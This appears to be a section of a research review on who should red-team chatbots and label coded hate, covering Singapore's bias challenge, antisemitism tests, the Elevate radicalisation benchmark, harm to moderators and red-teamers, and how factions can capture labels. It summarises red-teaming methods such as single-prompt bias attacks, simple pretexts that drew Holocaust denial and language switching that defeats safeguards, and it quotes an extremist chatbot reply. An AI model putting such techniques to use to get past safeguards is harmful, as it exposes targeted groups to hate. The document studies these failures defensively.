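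The red-teamers also helped design the test. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes workshops in which red-teamers and organisers identified the three main bias concerns in each country. A foreign team working from an American list of biases could have missed a local concern. IMDA also recommends consulting people locally so that the threshold for harm fits the country's expectations. But a threshold that suits most people in a country may not suit the minority that a stereotype is about.

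The most widely reported result, as Campaign Asia noted, was that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt. This is a share of the successful attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the models gave biased answers. It suggests that testers needed little technical skill, though they may still have needed to know which stereotype to ask about and how people express it in Thai or Vietnamese. IMDA could have tested this by giving testers from outside the region a translation tool and the same list of concerns. The online participants couldn't provide that comparison because they also came from the region.

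IMDA switched to data leaks for the next round. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested applications for them. An IMDA spokesperson said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which look robust in English can fail when users switch language or use regional slang. Speakers of that slang can help find such failures but are hardly needed to recognise them, because a leaked password looks much the same in any language.

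### Experts on antisemitism in New York

In 2026, the World Jewish Congress brought more than 45 experts in antisemitism, online hate, technology and digital rights to New York for two days to test leading chatbots. They came from universities, civil society and the technology sector, so most were outsiders to the communities that invent antisemitic codes. Some were presumably Jewish, and so targets of antisemitism, but Conspiracy Watch, a French observatory of conspiracy theories that took part, describes them by profession in its account.

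Testers used simple pretexts to get some systems to argue that the Holocaust didn't happen or to explain how to attack Jews violently. One chatbot confirmed that Hamas had used sexual violence on October 7, then cast doubt on the evidence when the user's stated identity changed. Yfat Barak-Cheney, who runs the institute that organised the event, had expected that it would take experts to trick the chatbots, but concluded afterwards that it was easier than people think.

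Her surprise that such simple pretexts worked is evidence against one reason for hiring experts. People who know nothing about antisemitism could probably have produced many of the same failures, and they would have recognised Holocaust denial or instructions for violence when they saw them.

Conspiracy Watch's own tests relied more on expertise. Its team asked chatbots about a popular YouTube conversation that Jewish advocacy groups had criticised for antisemitic tropes, including claims about a "Zionist lobby". Most of the systems failed to identify the antisemitic conspiracy theories when asked about them directly. On YouTube, Google's Gemini used the video's transcript to suggest follow-up questions that the testers considered conspiratorial. Someone who didn't know the tropes might have taken these for ordinary discussion questions, so a project needs people who know the background to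 recognise such output. However, the same experts chose the material and decided what a correct answer was, and Conspiracy Watch doesn't report giving the same tests to a group of non-experts. It expected the full findings to follow some months later.

### Elevate and conversations about extremism

The Christchurch Call Foundation supports the commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack online. Its Elevate benchmark tested 11 chatbots. Jankowicz (2026) discussed the benchmark with Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the Foundation, in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* Much previous research examined whether chatbots would help to plan attacks or write propaganda. Elevate focuses on an earlier stage, when someone is exploring an ideology or nursing a grievance.

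*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes conversations in which an AI, rather than a human insider, simulates a user vulnerable to radicalisation and talks to the chatbot over several turns. The scenarios draw on research into publicly available online material. A panel that includes researchers and practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism then checks whether the scenarios are realistic. The practitioners are expert outsiders, but they regularly hear former members describe how they once talked. Windeler and Rice don't mention any former members on the panel. Counting the scenarios that practitioners rejected or rewrote would be an easy way to measure what they contributed.

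In some scenarios the user seeks information, to test whether the chatbot recognises a risk and withholds all or part of an answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, to test whether the chatbot makes them more extreme. Rice told Jankowicz that the human evaluators disagreed about how much risk to tolerate, as had people the Foundation consulted on the criteria. A chatbot therefore fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it.

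As with annotators, a majority vote can hide a code that most judges miss. Suppose a chatbot repeats a coded slogan approvingly, and each of three judges has a 40% chance of recognising it. The chance that at least two do so is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

so the panel does worse than a single judge. The chance that at least one of them recognises it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Letting judges read one another's reasons before the final vote, as STAR's arbitrators did, would keep most of that advantage without letting one unusually strict judge decide every case.

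Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, argue that general categories such as "violent extremist content" hide differences in language and symbols between jihadists, the extreme right, incels and nihilistic groups. This is a reason to choose judges who know the specific movement, since someone who has worked for years with former neo-Nazis may be no better than a layperson at reading incel posts. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to draw on outside researchers and on practitioners in violence prevention.

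Some extremist answers can be recognised without insider knowledge. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of ISD's conversations. In one, Gab.ai's chatbot Arya told a user worried about migrant crime to arm his household and form a patrol of "trusted White men". In the other, the companion chatbot Nomi gradually stopped defending feminism over ten exchanges. Any attentive reader would notice the extremism in Arya's answer, and would notice the change in Nomi's answers by reading the conversation to the end.

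### The people who write the tests

Many developers and researchers test models on existing collections of prompts instead of running a live exercise. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse such collections. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although several thought it would help. If they are typical, few academic researchers have adopted STAR's practice of matching people to the group under attack. Only three interviewees worked in industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence about large AI companies.

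Twenty of the 22 studies treated red-teaming as a search through all possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. They evaluated methods by how often they succeeded and how varied their prompts were, and rarely examined whom a failure would harm. Nineteen tested only single prompts and replies. Such tests can't detect a phrase like "let him cook" changing from praise to mockery during a conversation.

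People who reused an existing collection also adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee found more than 100 harmful actions in a popular collection, but most were rewordings of the same few. People who started from scratch relied on their own judgment. One team collected social stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This filter could easily have removed stigmas that only their targets know about. Another interviewee couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

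None of these programmes used insiders. At most, they collected examples of what real users had done. One team studied an online community whose members discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, and sorted the members' attempts into six kinds of risk. This captures scenarios that a researcher might never invent, though the team still decided what counted as harmful.

Several interviewees left that decision to software because they had too many replies to read. This puts coded attacks at a disadvantage. If a judge raises no false alarms, then

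measured success = true success × share of harmful replies that the judge recognises

Suppose an insider's coded prompts draw a harmful reply 40% of the time, but an automated judge recognises only 30% of those replies. The measured success rate is 12%. An outsider's blunt prompts succeed only 20% of the time, but the judge recognises 90% of the harmful replies, so their measured rate is 18%. A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring prompts will discard the insider's, although they exposed the greater weakness. Recruiting insiders to write attacks is therefore of limited use unless people who know the code also judge the replies.

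### Can we estimate what insiders added?

Of the four programmes below, only STAR had people inside and outside a group do the same work.

| Programme | Main participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Members of the race or gender under attack | Outsiders, for both attacks and ratings |
| Singapore, 2024 | Local experts in culture and language | None reported |
| World Jewish Congress, 2026 | Expert outsiders, some probably also targets | None reported |
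| Elevate, 2026 | Researchers and practitioners | AI judges |

In STAR, insiders raised an estimated nine or so more hate speech flags per 100 conversations than outsiders, subject to the doubts about instructions and assignment. They had no proven advantage in attacking the model. Both results cover broad demographic groups in American English. The other programmes show that models fail in ways that matter to the participants, but they do not show that other people would have missed those failures. None of the four programmes is reported to have recruited speakers of an extremist cryptolect, and none tested drug slang.

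Success rates are also a poor measure of an insider's contribution, because new faults are worth more than repeats. It would be better to count the distinct faults that each team adds to those already known. Suppose a team of outsiders finds 40 faults. A second team of outsiders, working the same number of hours, also finds 40, but 28 of them are already known, so it adds 12. If a team of insiders is hired instead and finds only 30, of which 10 are already known, it adds 20, eight more than the second team of outsiders.

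The second team of outsiders is essential because any extra group will find something new. A separate panel that includes insiders and outsiders should decide which replies are harmful and which faults are duplicates, without knowing who wrote the attacks. The organisers could publish the counts without the prompts.

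## What does the work do to the insiders who take it on?

An insider who tests whether a chatbot will insult her own group has to provoke the insult and then read it. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how this affected 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and many assume that people who went to one are less able. The stereotype affects them in job interviews and even dating. Although this stereotype isn't coded language, the participants knew it from their own lives and had to use it against themselves.

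### Forty-five minutes with a chatbot

The recruitment notice warned of offensive material, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described their own experiences of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and told them where to find counselling.

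Each session took place by video call. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, participants had 45 minutes to draw harmful statements about *jibangdae* from a chatbot they already used, usually ChatGPT. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Participants could also stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. They then had a break with a five-minute breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing. In the debriefing, the researchers explained the study's purpose and told participants that discomfort was a natural response. Participants could ask for free counselling for a week afterwards.

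They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Because they scored their own attacks, their 63% success rate isn't comparable with the rates in STAR, where other people did the judging.

Participants answered the same psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
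| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to apply the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one values one's group and its standing) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | Not significant | |
| Positive feelings | Not significant | |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 means about 86% of people became more distressed, and 0.47 means collective self-esteem fell for about 68%. The effect size measures how consistent a change was, so a large one can still reflect a change of only a few points on the questionnaire.

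Kim and colleagues conclude that the task damaged participants' view of their group (collective self-esteem) but not of themselves (individual self-esteem), perhaps because they saw their pain as useful to others. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that difference. Individual self-esteem also fell in the sample, with an effect size of about 0.27 based on the published test statistics. The true effect could be anything from a rise of 0.2 to a fall of 0.7, so individual self-esteem may have fallen as much as collective self-esteem did.

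Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's statements instead of disputing them. Others felt ashamed or felt that their own future might not turn out well. Several took the chatbot's answers as society's real opinion. One said that when an AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

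Failed attacks could hurt too. One participant never got the chatbot to say anything harmful, but felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make it agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior. Some others felt relieved when the chatbot refused, because the refusal suggested that it had also learned kinder views.

Yet 14 of the 20 participants wanted more than 45 minutes. Many described a sense of agency from finding AI's faults after having relied on it, and some were glad of a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination. One participant found the work hurtful but thought that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. Someone who thinks this way may well continue after she should stop, so a project can't rely on volunteers' enthusiasm to judge when they have had enough.

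### Would outsiders have been less upset?

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so their results can't show that insiders suffer more. Graduates of prestigious Seoul universities might have found the same replies just as unpleasant, or even more shocking if they had never heard such things said aloud. Some of the rise in distress could also have come from the effort of the task, which participants rated at 8.4 out of 10, from being observed, or from answering questions about discrimination beforehand.

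A better test would have insiders and outsiders attack the *jibangdae* stereotype, while two similar groups attacked a stereotype about somebody else. If insiders' distress rose more than outsiders' only in the first task, their personal connection to the stereotype would be the likely cause. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

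The other large gap is that the researchers took their last measurements right after the task. Nobody reported lasting distress during the week in which counselling was available, but relying on people to come forward is a weaker check than contacting all of them a month later. Kim and colleagues accept both limitations. Their study shows that a short, carefully supervised session was followed by a clear rise in distress, but not how long the distress lasted or how a year of this work would affect people.

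### Playing the attacker

Unlike annotators, who read hostile material, red-teamers help to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries risks of its own. They base the argument on research into other activities rather than new data from red-teamers. For example, American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who had not, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen.

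That comparison is a stretch, because a red-teamer hurts nobody and is trying to prevent harm. A closer example of theirs is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a woman they knew wasn't real, and their bodies still showed signs of stress. The response was weaker but measurable when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. The study measured stress during the task, not lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that the red-teamers in Anthropic's study felt positive about their work.

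Direct evidence about professional red-teamers is thin. *AURA* (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team, but only nine were red-teamers. In interviews, one worker described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs", absorb how people talked there and bring the language back to the team. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more frustrated by the task had larger rises in negative feelings (r = 0.54), but they don't report whether distress correlated with the number of successful attacks.

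Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing "de-roling" from the theatre, where actors use set routines to separate themselves from a character. A red-teamer might use a separate account for attacks, imagine the malicious user as another person, and discuss afterwards how the role felt. These routines seem well suited to an outsider who plays a neo-Nazi. But imagining the character as a separate person probably wouldn't work as well for a former neo-Nazi, who would be playing someone he used to be, or for a target, who would be playing someone who used to torment her.

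### Material, pay and contract

Far more people have moderated content for a living than have red-teamed, and research on moderators helps separate the effects of the material from those of the job. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who didn't expect to see distressing content. The two groups had similar incomes, hours and education. All participants filled in questionnaires, and trained interviewers then assessed them for mental disorders.

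| | Moderators | Labellers and support workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Major depression in the past, by interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Questionnaires suggested five cases of PTSD among the moderators, but interviewers found one. They rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe on average than the other group's, though still mild, and found a current mood disorder in three moderators and nobody in the other group. Because the two groups were paid alike, these differences are more likely to come from the material than from pay. They may also predate the job, since the researchers didn't assess people before they started. The past depression,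 for instance, could have come before the moderation work.

Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in countries such as India and the Philippines. Nearly four-fifths of them earned no more than $30,000 a year, while most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000. Yet the rates of probable depression were similar, at 48.5% in the international group and 42.1% in Seattle, so good pay doesn't seem to make the material harmless. In both samples, people who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously had fewer symptoms of depression, but depression may also make people judge their employer more harshly.

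The material and the contract can both harm the same moderator, as they did an Ethiopian working in Nairobi. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) calls him Wabe to protect him. He reviewed Facebook posts for the contractor Sama. In January 2022 he opened a video of a massacre in his home country and recognised people he had grown up with. A moderator from elsewhere would have seen a horrifying video of strangers, so this part of the harm came from being an insider.

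The rest came from his working conditions. His supervisor refused him a five-minute break. He earned less than two dollars an hour, and couldn't easily leave the job because he had been tortured and imprisoned in Ethiopia. Sama disputes the general picture, saying it paid its Kenyan workers four times the local minimum wage and gave them unlimited counselling, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Content moderators sue Facebook, Sama over work trauma*.

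*Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that the head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital diagnosed more than 140 moderators with PTSD and other conditions. The evidence is clinical rather than based on questionnaire scores, but lawyers filed it in a lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Sama. People who join such a lawsuit are probably more unwell than the average moderator, and there was no comparison group. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many people became ill, but they don't show how common illness is among moderators or how much of it was caused by the videos rather than by low pay and insecure residence.

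Contracts can also make it hard to get help or compensation. *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes James Oyange, who thought he was starting a customer service job and learned only at work that he would be moderating violent content. He therefore could not have consented to the risk when he took the job. Oyange later alleged that his employer dismissed him for seeking better conditions (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Former content moderator threatens lawsuit against Bytedance and Majorel*).

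*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was closing and selling its assets. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the dispute over whether Meta can avoid responsibility because it never formally employed the moderators. Insiders whom an AI company hires through a contractor for a few weeks could be in the same position if they become ill a year later. The problem extends beyond social media posts. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports on a new case in which former moderators say they also helped train Meta's AI.

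### Risks particular to insiders

Content moderators have already faced two dangers that weigh especially on insiders, exposure and retaliation. Fortune (2017) reported that a bug in Facebook's software showed the personal profiles of more than 1,000 moderators to users they had policed, including suspected terrorists. One of those moderators had come to Ireland from Iraq as a child asylum seeker. Engadget (2017) reports that Facebook offered him a home alarm and transport to work, but he fled the country because he feared that the Islamic State group would kill him. Facebook told AP that it had no evidence of threats against anyone affected.

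Moderators in Kenya say members of the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group, threatened them to make them stop removing its videos. Reuters' *Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024) draws on their sworn statements in a lawsuit. One moderator said he received a message listing his and his colleagues' names and addresses, and that he had since been afraid to visit his family in Ethiopia. The moderators say Sama, the contractor, first accused them of inventing the threats and later moved one of them to a safehouse. No court has ruled on these claims, and Sama told Reuters it couldn't comment.

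An outsider would be in less danger from such a group because it would know less about where to find his relatives. A former member of an extremist forum is even easier to reach, because his old associates may know his name and habits, and may recognise his writing style if someone publishes his explanations.

The remaining risks are inferred from how the work is done; Kim and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues and *AURA* did not measure them. The first is that someone who has recovered from an eating disorder, self-harm or drug use could relapse, because she would spend her working day reading the kind of posts that once accompanied it. A questionnaire at the end of a session wouldn't detect a relapse three weeks later.

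A single project would struggle to detect an increase in relapses, even with good follow-up. Suppose 10% of people in recovery would relapse within three months anyway, and the work raises this to 15%. Among 20 annotators, that would mean an average of three relapses instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 680 annotators and as many similar people who don't do the work. Projects would have to pool their records to come close to that. A report of no relapses from a small project is therefore very little evidence that the work is safe.

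Renewed contact is a risk mainly for people who have left an extremist group or a gang. Their slang goes out of date, and the obvious way to update it is to go back to the forum, perhaps under an old account, and talk to people they know. A project can avoid this by giving them copies of posts with the names removed. But the Chicago insiders often understood a tweet because they knew who had written it and who had just died, so removing names makes the work safer but somewhat less accurate.

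Finally, the work may amount to informing on friends. An insider in Frey and colleagues' project could recognise that a man's tweet about marijuana was a boast about a killing he had allegedly committed. A note explaining this helps a classifier, but it could also interest the police. Researchers can promise not to hand over such notes, but a court order may force them to break that promise. A project can reduce the danger by using older posts, leaving out posts by people the annotator knows, and keeping real names and details of crimes out of the explanations. It should also tell recruits before they start what it would have to report, such as an immediate threat to someone's life.

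### Which protections help?

The most obvious protection is to limit exposure, but it isn't clear what the limit should be. In *AURA*'s survey, people who spent more hours a week on harmful content slept worse (r = 0.36). Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours predicted little, but most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, so the study couldn't show what eight hours would do. Kim and colleagues found effects after 45 minutes. A short session therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it lets a project check on people before the next one.

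The right to stop is easy to grant and clearly useful, as Wabe's refused break shows. It only works if stopping carries no penalty. Kim and colleagues met that condition by promising full pay, but a worker paid per post loses money with every pause. Workers should also be able to decline particular topics without explaining why, so that a woman with a history of self-harm can skip posts about it and still label drug slang.

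Counselling is harder to assess. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Spence and colleagues in which moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. This doesn't show that counselling fails, since the most distressed people have the most reason to seek it, and it may have helped them without bringing their distress down to the average. Some moderators avoid company counsellors because they fear their employer will hear what they say, and others don't want to burden the counsellor with what they have seen. An independent counsellor, whom the company pays but can't question, would address the first concern.

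Support from colleagues looks promising, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests that it may be among the most effective measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms of depression. Confidentiality agreements can prevent these conversations, so they should explicitly allow workers to discuss how the work makes them feel. Insiders may also lack colleagues from their own community, because a project may hire only one or two. Putting several former members in a group could help, but it could also revive old loyalties or, in the case of eating disorder communities, old rivalries, so a trained facilitator would be sensible.

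Software can soften some material. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites earlier research in which moderators judged blurred or grey images about as accurately as the originals. This would have helped Wabe more than someone labelling coded text, who has to read the hurtful words themselves. Red-teamers can more simply divide the work. One red-teamer in *AURA* found it reassuring to run prompts from a prepared list because someone else had written them. An insider could likewise explain a code and suggest a scenario, then let an outsider talk to the chatbot. The insider would read only the replies whose meaning was in doubt.

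Pay affects whether people can afford to refuse work or get treatment, though it doesn't prevent distress. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The scholars who labelled extremist vocabulary for De Kock and colleagues received $37 an hour. Wages differ between countries, so these figures don't prove that projects undervalue insiders, but Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect participants' emotional effort and knowledge. Very high pay, however, may tempt someone in debt to hide symptoms or take a job that could cause a relapse.

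Anonymity conflicts with the wish to keep every annotator's labels. Suppose a project publishes the labels of 30 former extremists, and gives each person's age in five bands, gender as man or woman, and home region out of six. That makes 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 combinations. If the 30 people fall into them at random, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

(59/60)²⁹ ≈ 61%

so most of them would be the only person in the dataset who fits their description. An old associate who knew that someone had taken part could then find all his labels. Projects can keep each person's labels together under a random number and leave out the personal details. In Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, such details hardly improved predictions anyway, so little would be lost.

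These measures mostly come from other jobs or from common sense. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that long-term studies of content moderators are scarce and draws on research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. Kim and colleagues used nearly all the protections at once and didn't test them separately, so their study can't show whether any one of them, such as the breathing exercise, helped. Projects with enough people could test individual measures by randomly assigning some features, such as session length or the kind of debriefing, while giving everyone access to care and the right to stop.

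### Does screening exclude the people who know most?

Screening can also deprive a project of expertise. The person who spent five years on a self-harm forum may be both the best at interpreting its language and the most likely to relapse. If a project turns away everyone with symptoms, it may be left with people who were never deeply involved. Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks (r = 0.49), which gives this worry some support. But participants judged their own attacks, and a more sensitive person may count more replies as harmful.

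We also don't know how well the screening worked. Five of the 20 people who passed it still had worrying reactions. The seven who didn't pass never did the task, so we can't tell whether they would have fared worse. Giving the task to people who seem vulnerable to find out would be unethical, but researchers could record milder warning signs among those they accept and check whether these predict later distress.

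Screening people for particular tasks instead of the whole project reduces the difficulty. Someone with current trauma symptoms shouldn't spend 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce insults, but might safely spend ten minutes telling a researcher what a word means or checking a codebook entry. For self-harm, clinicians could then read most of the posts, though they would judge tone less accurately than insiders.

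Screening also requires people to reveal their medical history to someone who may hire them, so a clinician outside the project should see the answers and tell the project only which tasks suit the person. Where the risk is moderate, an adult who understands it should usually be allowed to decide for herself. But she has little choice if she needs the job to pay her rent, so a project should offer people who fail the screening other work at the same rate.

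## Can a group, or whoever selects its members, capture the labels?

A faction, a gatekeeper or the paying client captures the labels when it controls them to serve its own interest. Honest disagreement about how much a post hurts is not capture. Capture also doesn't require anyone to lie. A careful annotator can produce captured labels if one organisation chose everyone on the project, if an advocacy group wrote the definition she applies, or if the client discards the answers it dislikes.

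### Why a small community is easier to capture

Suppose three annotators judge each post and the majority decides. Members of a faction always give the faction's answer, and everyone else labels correctly. If the project draws its annotators at random from a large pool in which 10% belong to the faction, the chance that at least two of the three do is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Suppose only five insiders are available and two belong to the faction. Three of the ten possible groups of three include both faction members, so the faction decides 30% of the posts.

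A faction needs fewer people to capture a small pool. Two people make up 40% of a pool of five, but it would take 80 to reach the same share of a pool of 200. The project also can't dismiss the two without losing much of its expertise. The voting rule doesn't explain the difference, because a faction with 40% of a large pool would control about 35% of the panels, slightly more than in the small pool.

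Even one dishonest member makes a panel less accurate when the others make mistakes. If five honest insiders each independently mislabel 20% of the difficult posts, a panel of three drawn at random from them reaches the wrong majority about 10% of the time. If one of the five instead always gives the wrong label, the figure rises to 26%.

Some communities are this small. Ireland has about 2,200 Jews, according to the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland's *Antisemitic Incident Report* (2026). If one in a hundred knew the latest antisemitic slang and wanted to read it full-time, a project would have about 22 candidates before any screening.

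### Mislabelling on purpose

Nobody appears to have documented a hired insider who deliberately mislabelled coded language. The closest known case is "Operation Google", a campaign that 4chan users started in 2016 after Google's subsidiary Jigsaw presented Conversation AI, its software for detecting online abuse. The users began using company names as slurs. Couts explained in the Daily Dot that they at first wanted everyone to know what the names meant, because they aimed to mislead the software. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* gives the example of "Google", which the 4chan users used to mean a Black person in the hope that Google would filter out its own name.

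The plan could have worked even if every annotator was honest. An annotator who knew the code would correctly label such a post as hateful, and a crude classifier trained on such labels might then treat the company's name as a sign of hate. There is no evidence that this happened, and a project can guard against it by including plenty of innocent posts that contain the same word.

Research on Community Notes gives a better idea of what an organised faction could do. Volunteers on X write notes correcting posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The algorithm infers each rater's outlook from past ratings, so a group can prepare accounts that seem to hold opposing views and then use them all to support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) used X's historical data to estimate that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could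 have crossed the threshold for being shown this way with fewer than ten ratings.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated bad raters who suppressed helpful notes instead. Making between 5% and 20% of raters bad was enough to ruin the system, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated raters could suppress all the notes they targeted and leave the rest largely unaffected. A labelling project could easily overlook such an attack, because if 2% of its posts concern the faction and the faction wins every vote on them, the other 98% of the labels can still be perfect.

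These are estimates of what attackers could achieve, not observed attacks. A project that interviews its annotators is also harder to infiltrate than a website. X has also deployed a defence from the *Gaming Consensus* research that filters ratings using a sample of the rater population.

A disloyal annotator could instead label everything correctly and tell the group which terms the project knows. No such leak seems to be on record either. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which describes a hate speech dataset written by 20 annotators, acknowledges a similar risk that anyone who studies the resulting models could learn what they misclassify and use that to avoid detection. People can already find a public filter's gaps by testing posts on it, so a leak adds little. Leaking a private codebook of recent terms would help the group more, because members could drop every term in it at once.

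### The organisation that makes the introductions

Outsiders can pose as insiders, which is one reason to recruit through a known organisation. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Operation My Fellow Jews* describes a campaign in which 4chan users posed as Jews on fake Twitter accounts to spread antisemitism. The thread that launched it drew 348 replies in under four hours, on a board where the average thread got about 40. People willing to do this unpaid might well apply for paid work as annotators.

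But an organisation that vouches for people also selects them. In Chicago, the violence prevention organisation recommended both insiders, one of whom was its own outreach worker, and the researchers interviewed them in its building. Such an organisation probably knows many people who take threats seriously, and an employee may be reluctant to call a hostile post harmless while at her workplace. This may partly explain why the two insiders flagged so much more aggression than the students did.

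There is no evidence that the organisation tried to influence the labels. Patton and colleagues had asked it for people who knew the local language and gang activity and used Twitter, and a researcher then checked their expertise. But because both insiders came from one source, nobody can tell the community's view from the organisation's. A church or a school in the same streets might have recommended people with a different idea of what counts as a threat.

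### When an advocacy group brings its own definition

The best-documented disputes about definitions involve trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. They judge live posts instead of training examples, but the dispute over whose reading should count is the same. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that national regulators had approved 90 of them in 22 countries by November 2026. The Law Society Gazette's *CnaM names three more as ‘trusted flaggers’* (2026) lists the legal conditions. An applicant must have expertise in illegal content, be independent of online platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. The list doesn't include independence from a government or a cause.

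In June 2026, Ireland's media regulator approved the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland to flag illegal antisemitic material. The Ditch obtained the council's application under freedom of information law and reported on it in *Jewish Representative Council of Ireland told media regulator it classifies content critical*. The council planned to use the definition of antisemitism published by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. The definition's examples of antisemitism include calling Israel's existence racist and comparing Israeli policy to Nazism.

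Ireland's human rights commission, IHREC (2025), calls the definition contested and notes that more than 100 civil society organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, urged the United Nations not to adopt it. They argue that people often use it to label criticism of Israel as antisemitic, which stifles debate about the treatment of Palestinians. The Ditch adds that the objectors include the Israeli group B'Tselem, and that Gabor Maté, a Holocaust survivor, has compared Israeli policy to Nazism. Jews therefore disagree about the definition among themselves as well as with outsiders, and a council that applies it is taking a side.

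The council replies that criticism of Israel isn't inherently antisemitic but can become so, for example when it uses antisemitic tropes (The Irish Times, 2025). It also has a strong case for insider reporting. The Irish state has no official system for recording antisemitic incidents, and within six months of opening its own, the council received 143 accounts of incidents that nobody had documented before. In *Statement by Minister Helen McEntee*, McEntee thanked the council for this work and said the government was committed to giving effect to the IHRA definition.

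The regulator settled part of the dispute in July 2025, when it objected that the definition has no force in Irish or EU law and the council accepted that its reports must meet legal standards. The council now says it will use the definition only internally, to help describe material as potentially antisemitic. The definition and the law differ in practice. For instance, the council acknowledged that Ireland's hate offences law doesn't criminalise Holocaust denial, which hardly anyone would defend as legitimate criticism of Israel.

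The advocacy group's definition didn't become the rule for reporting, but it can still influence which posts the council looks for. One of its strategy documents also mentioned consulting platforms' own policies on content that is lawful but harmful. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year, and the council's first report should show how often platforms reject its notices.

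### A flagger that depends on the state

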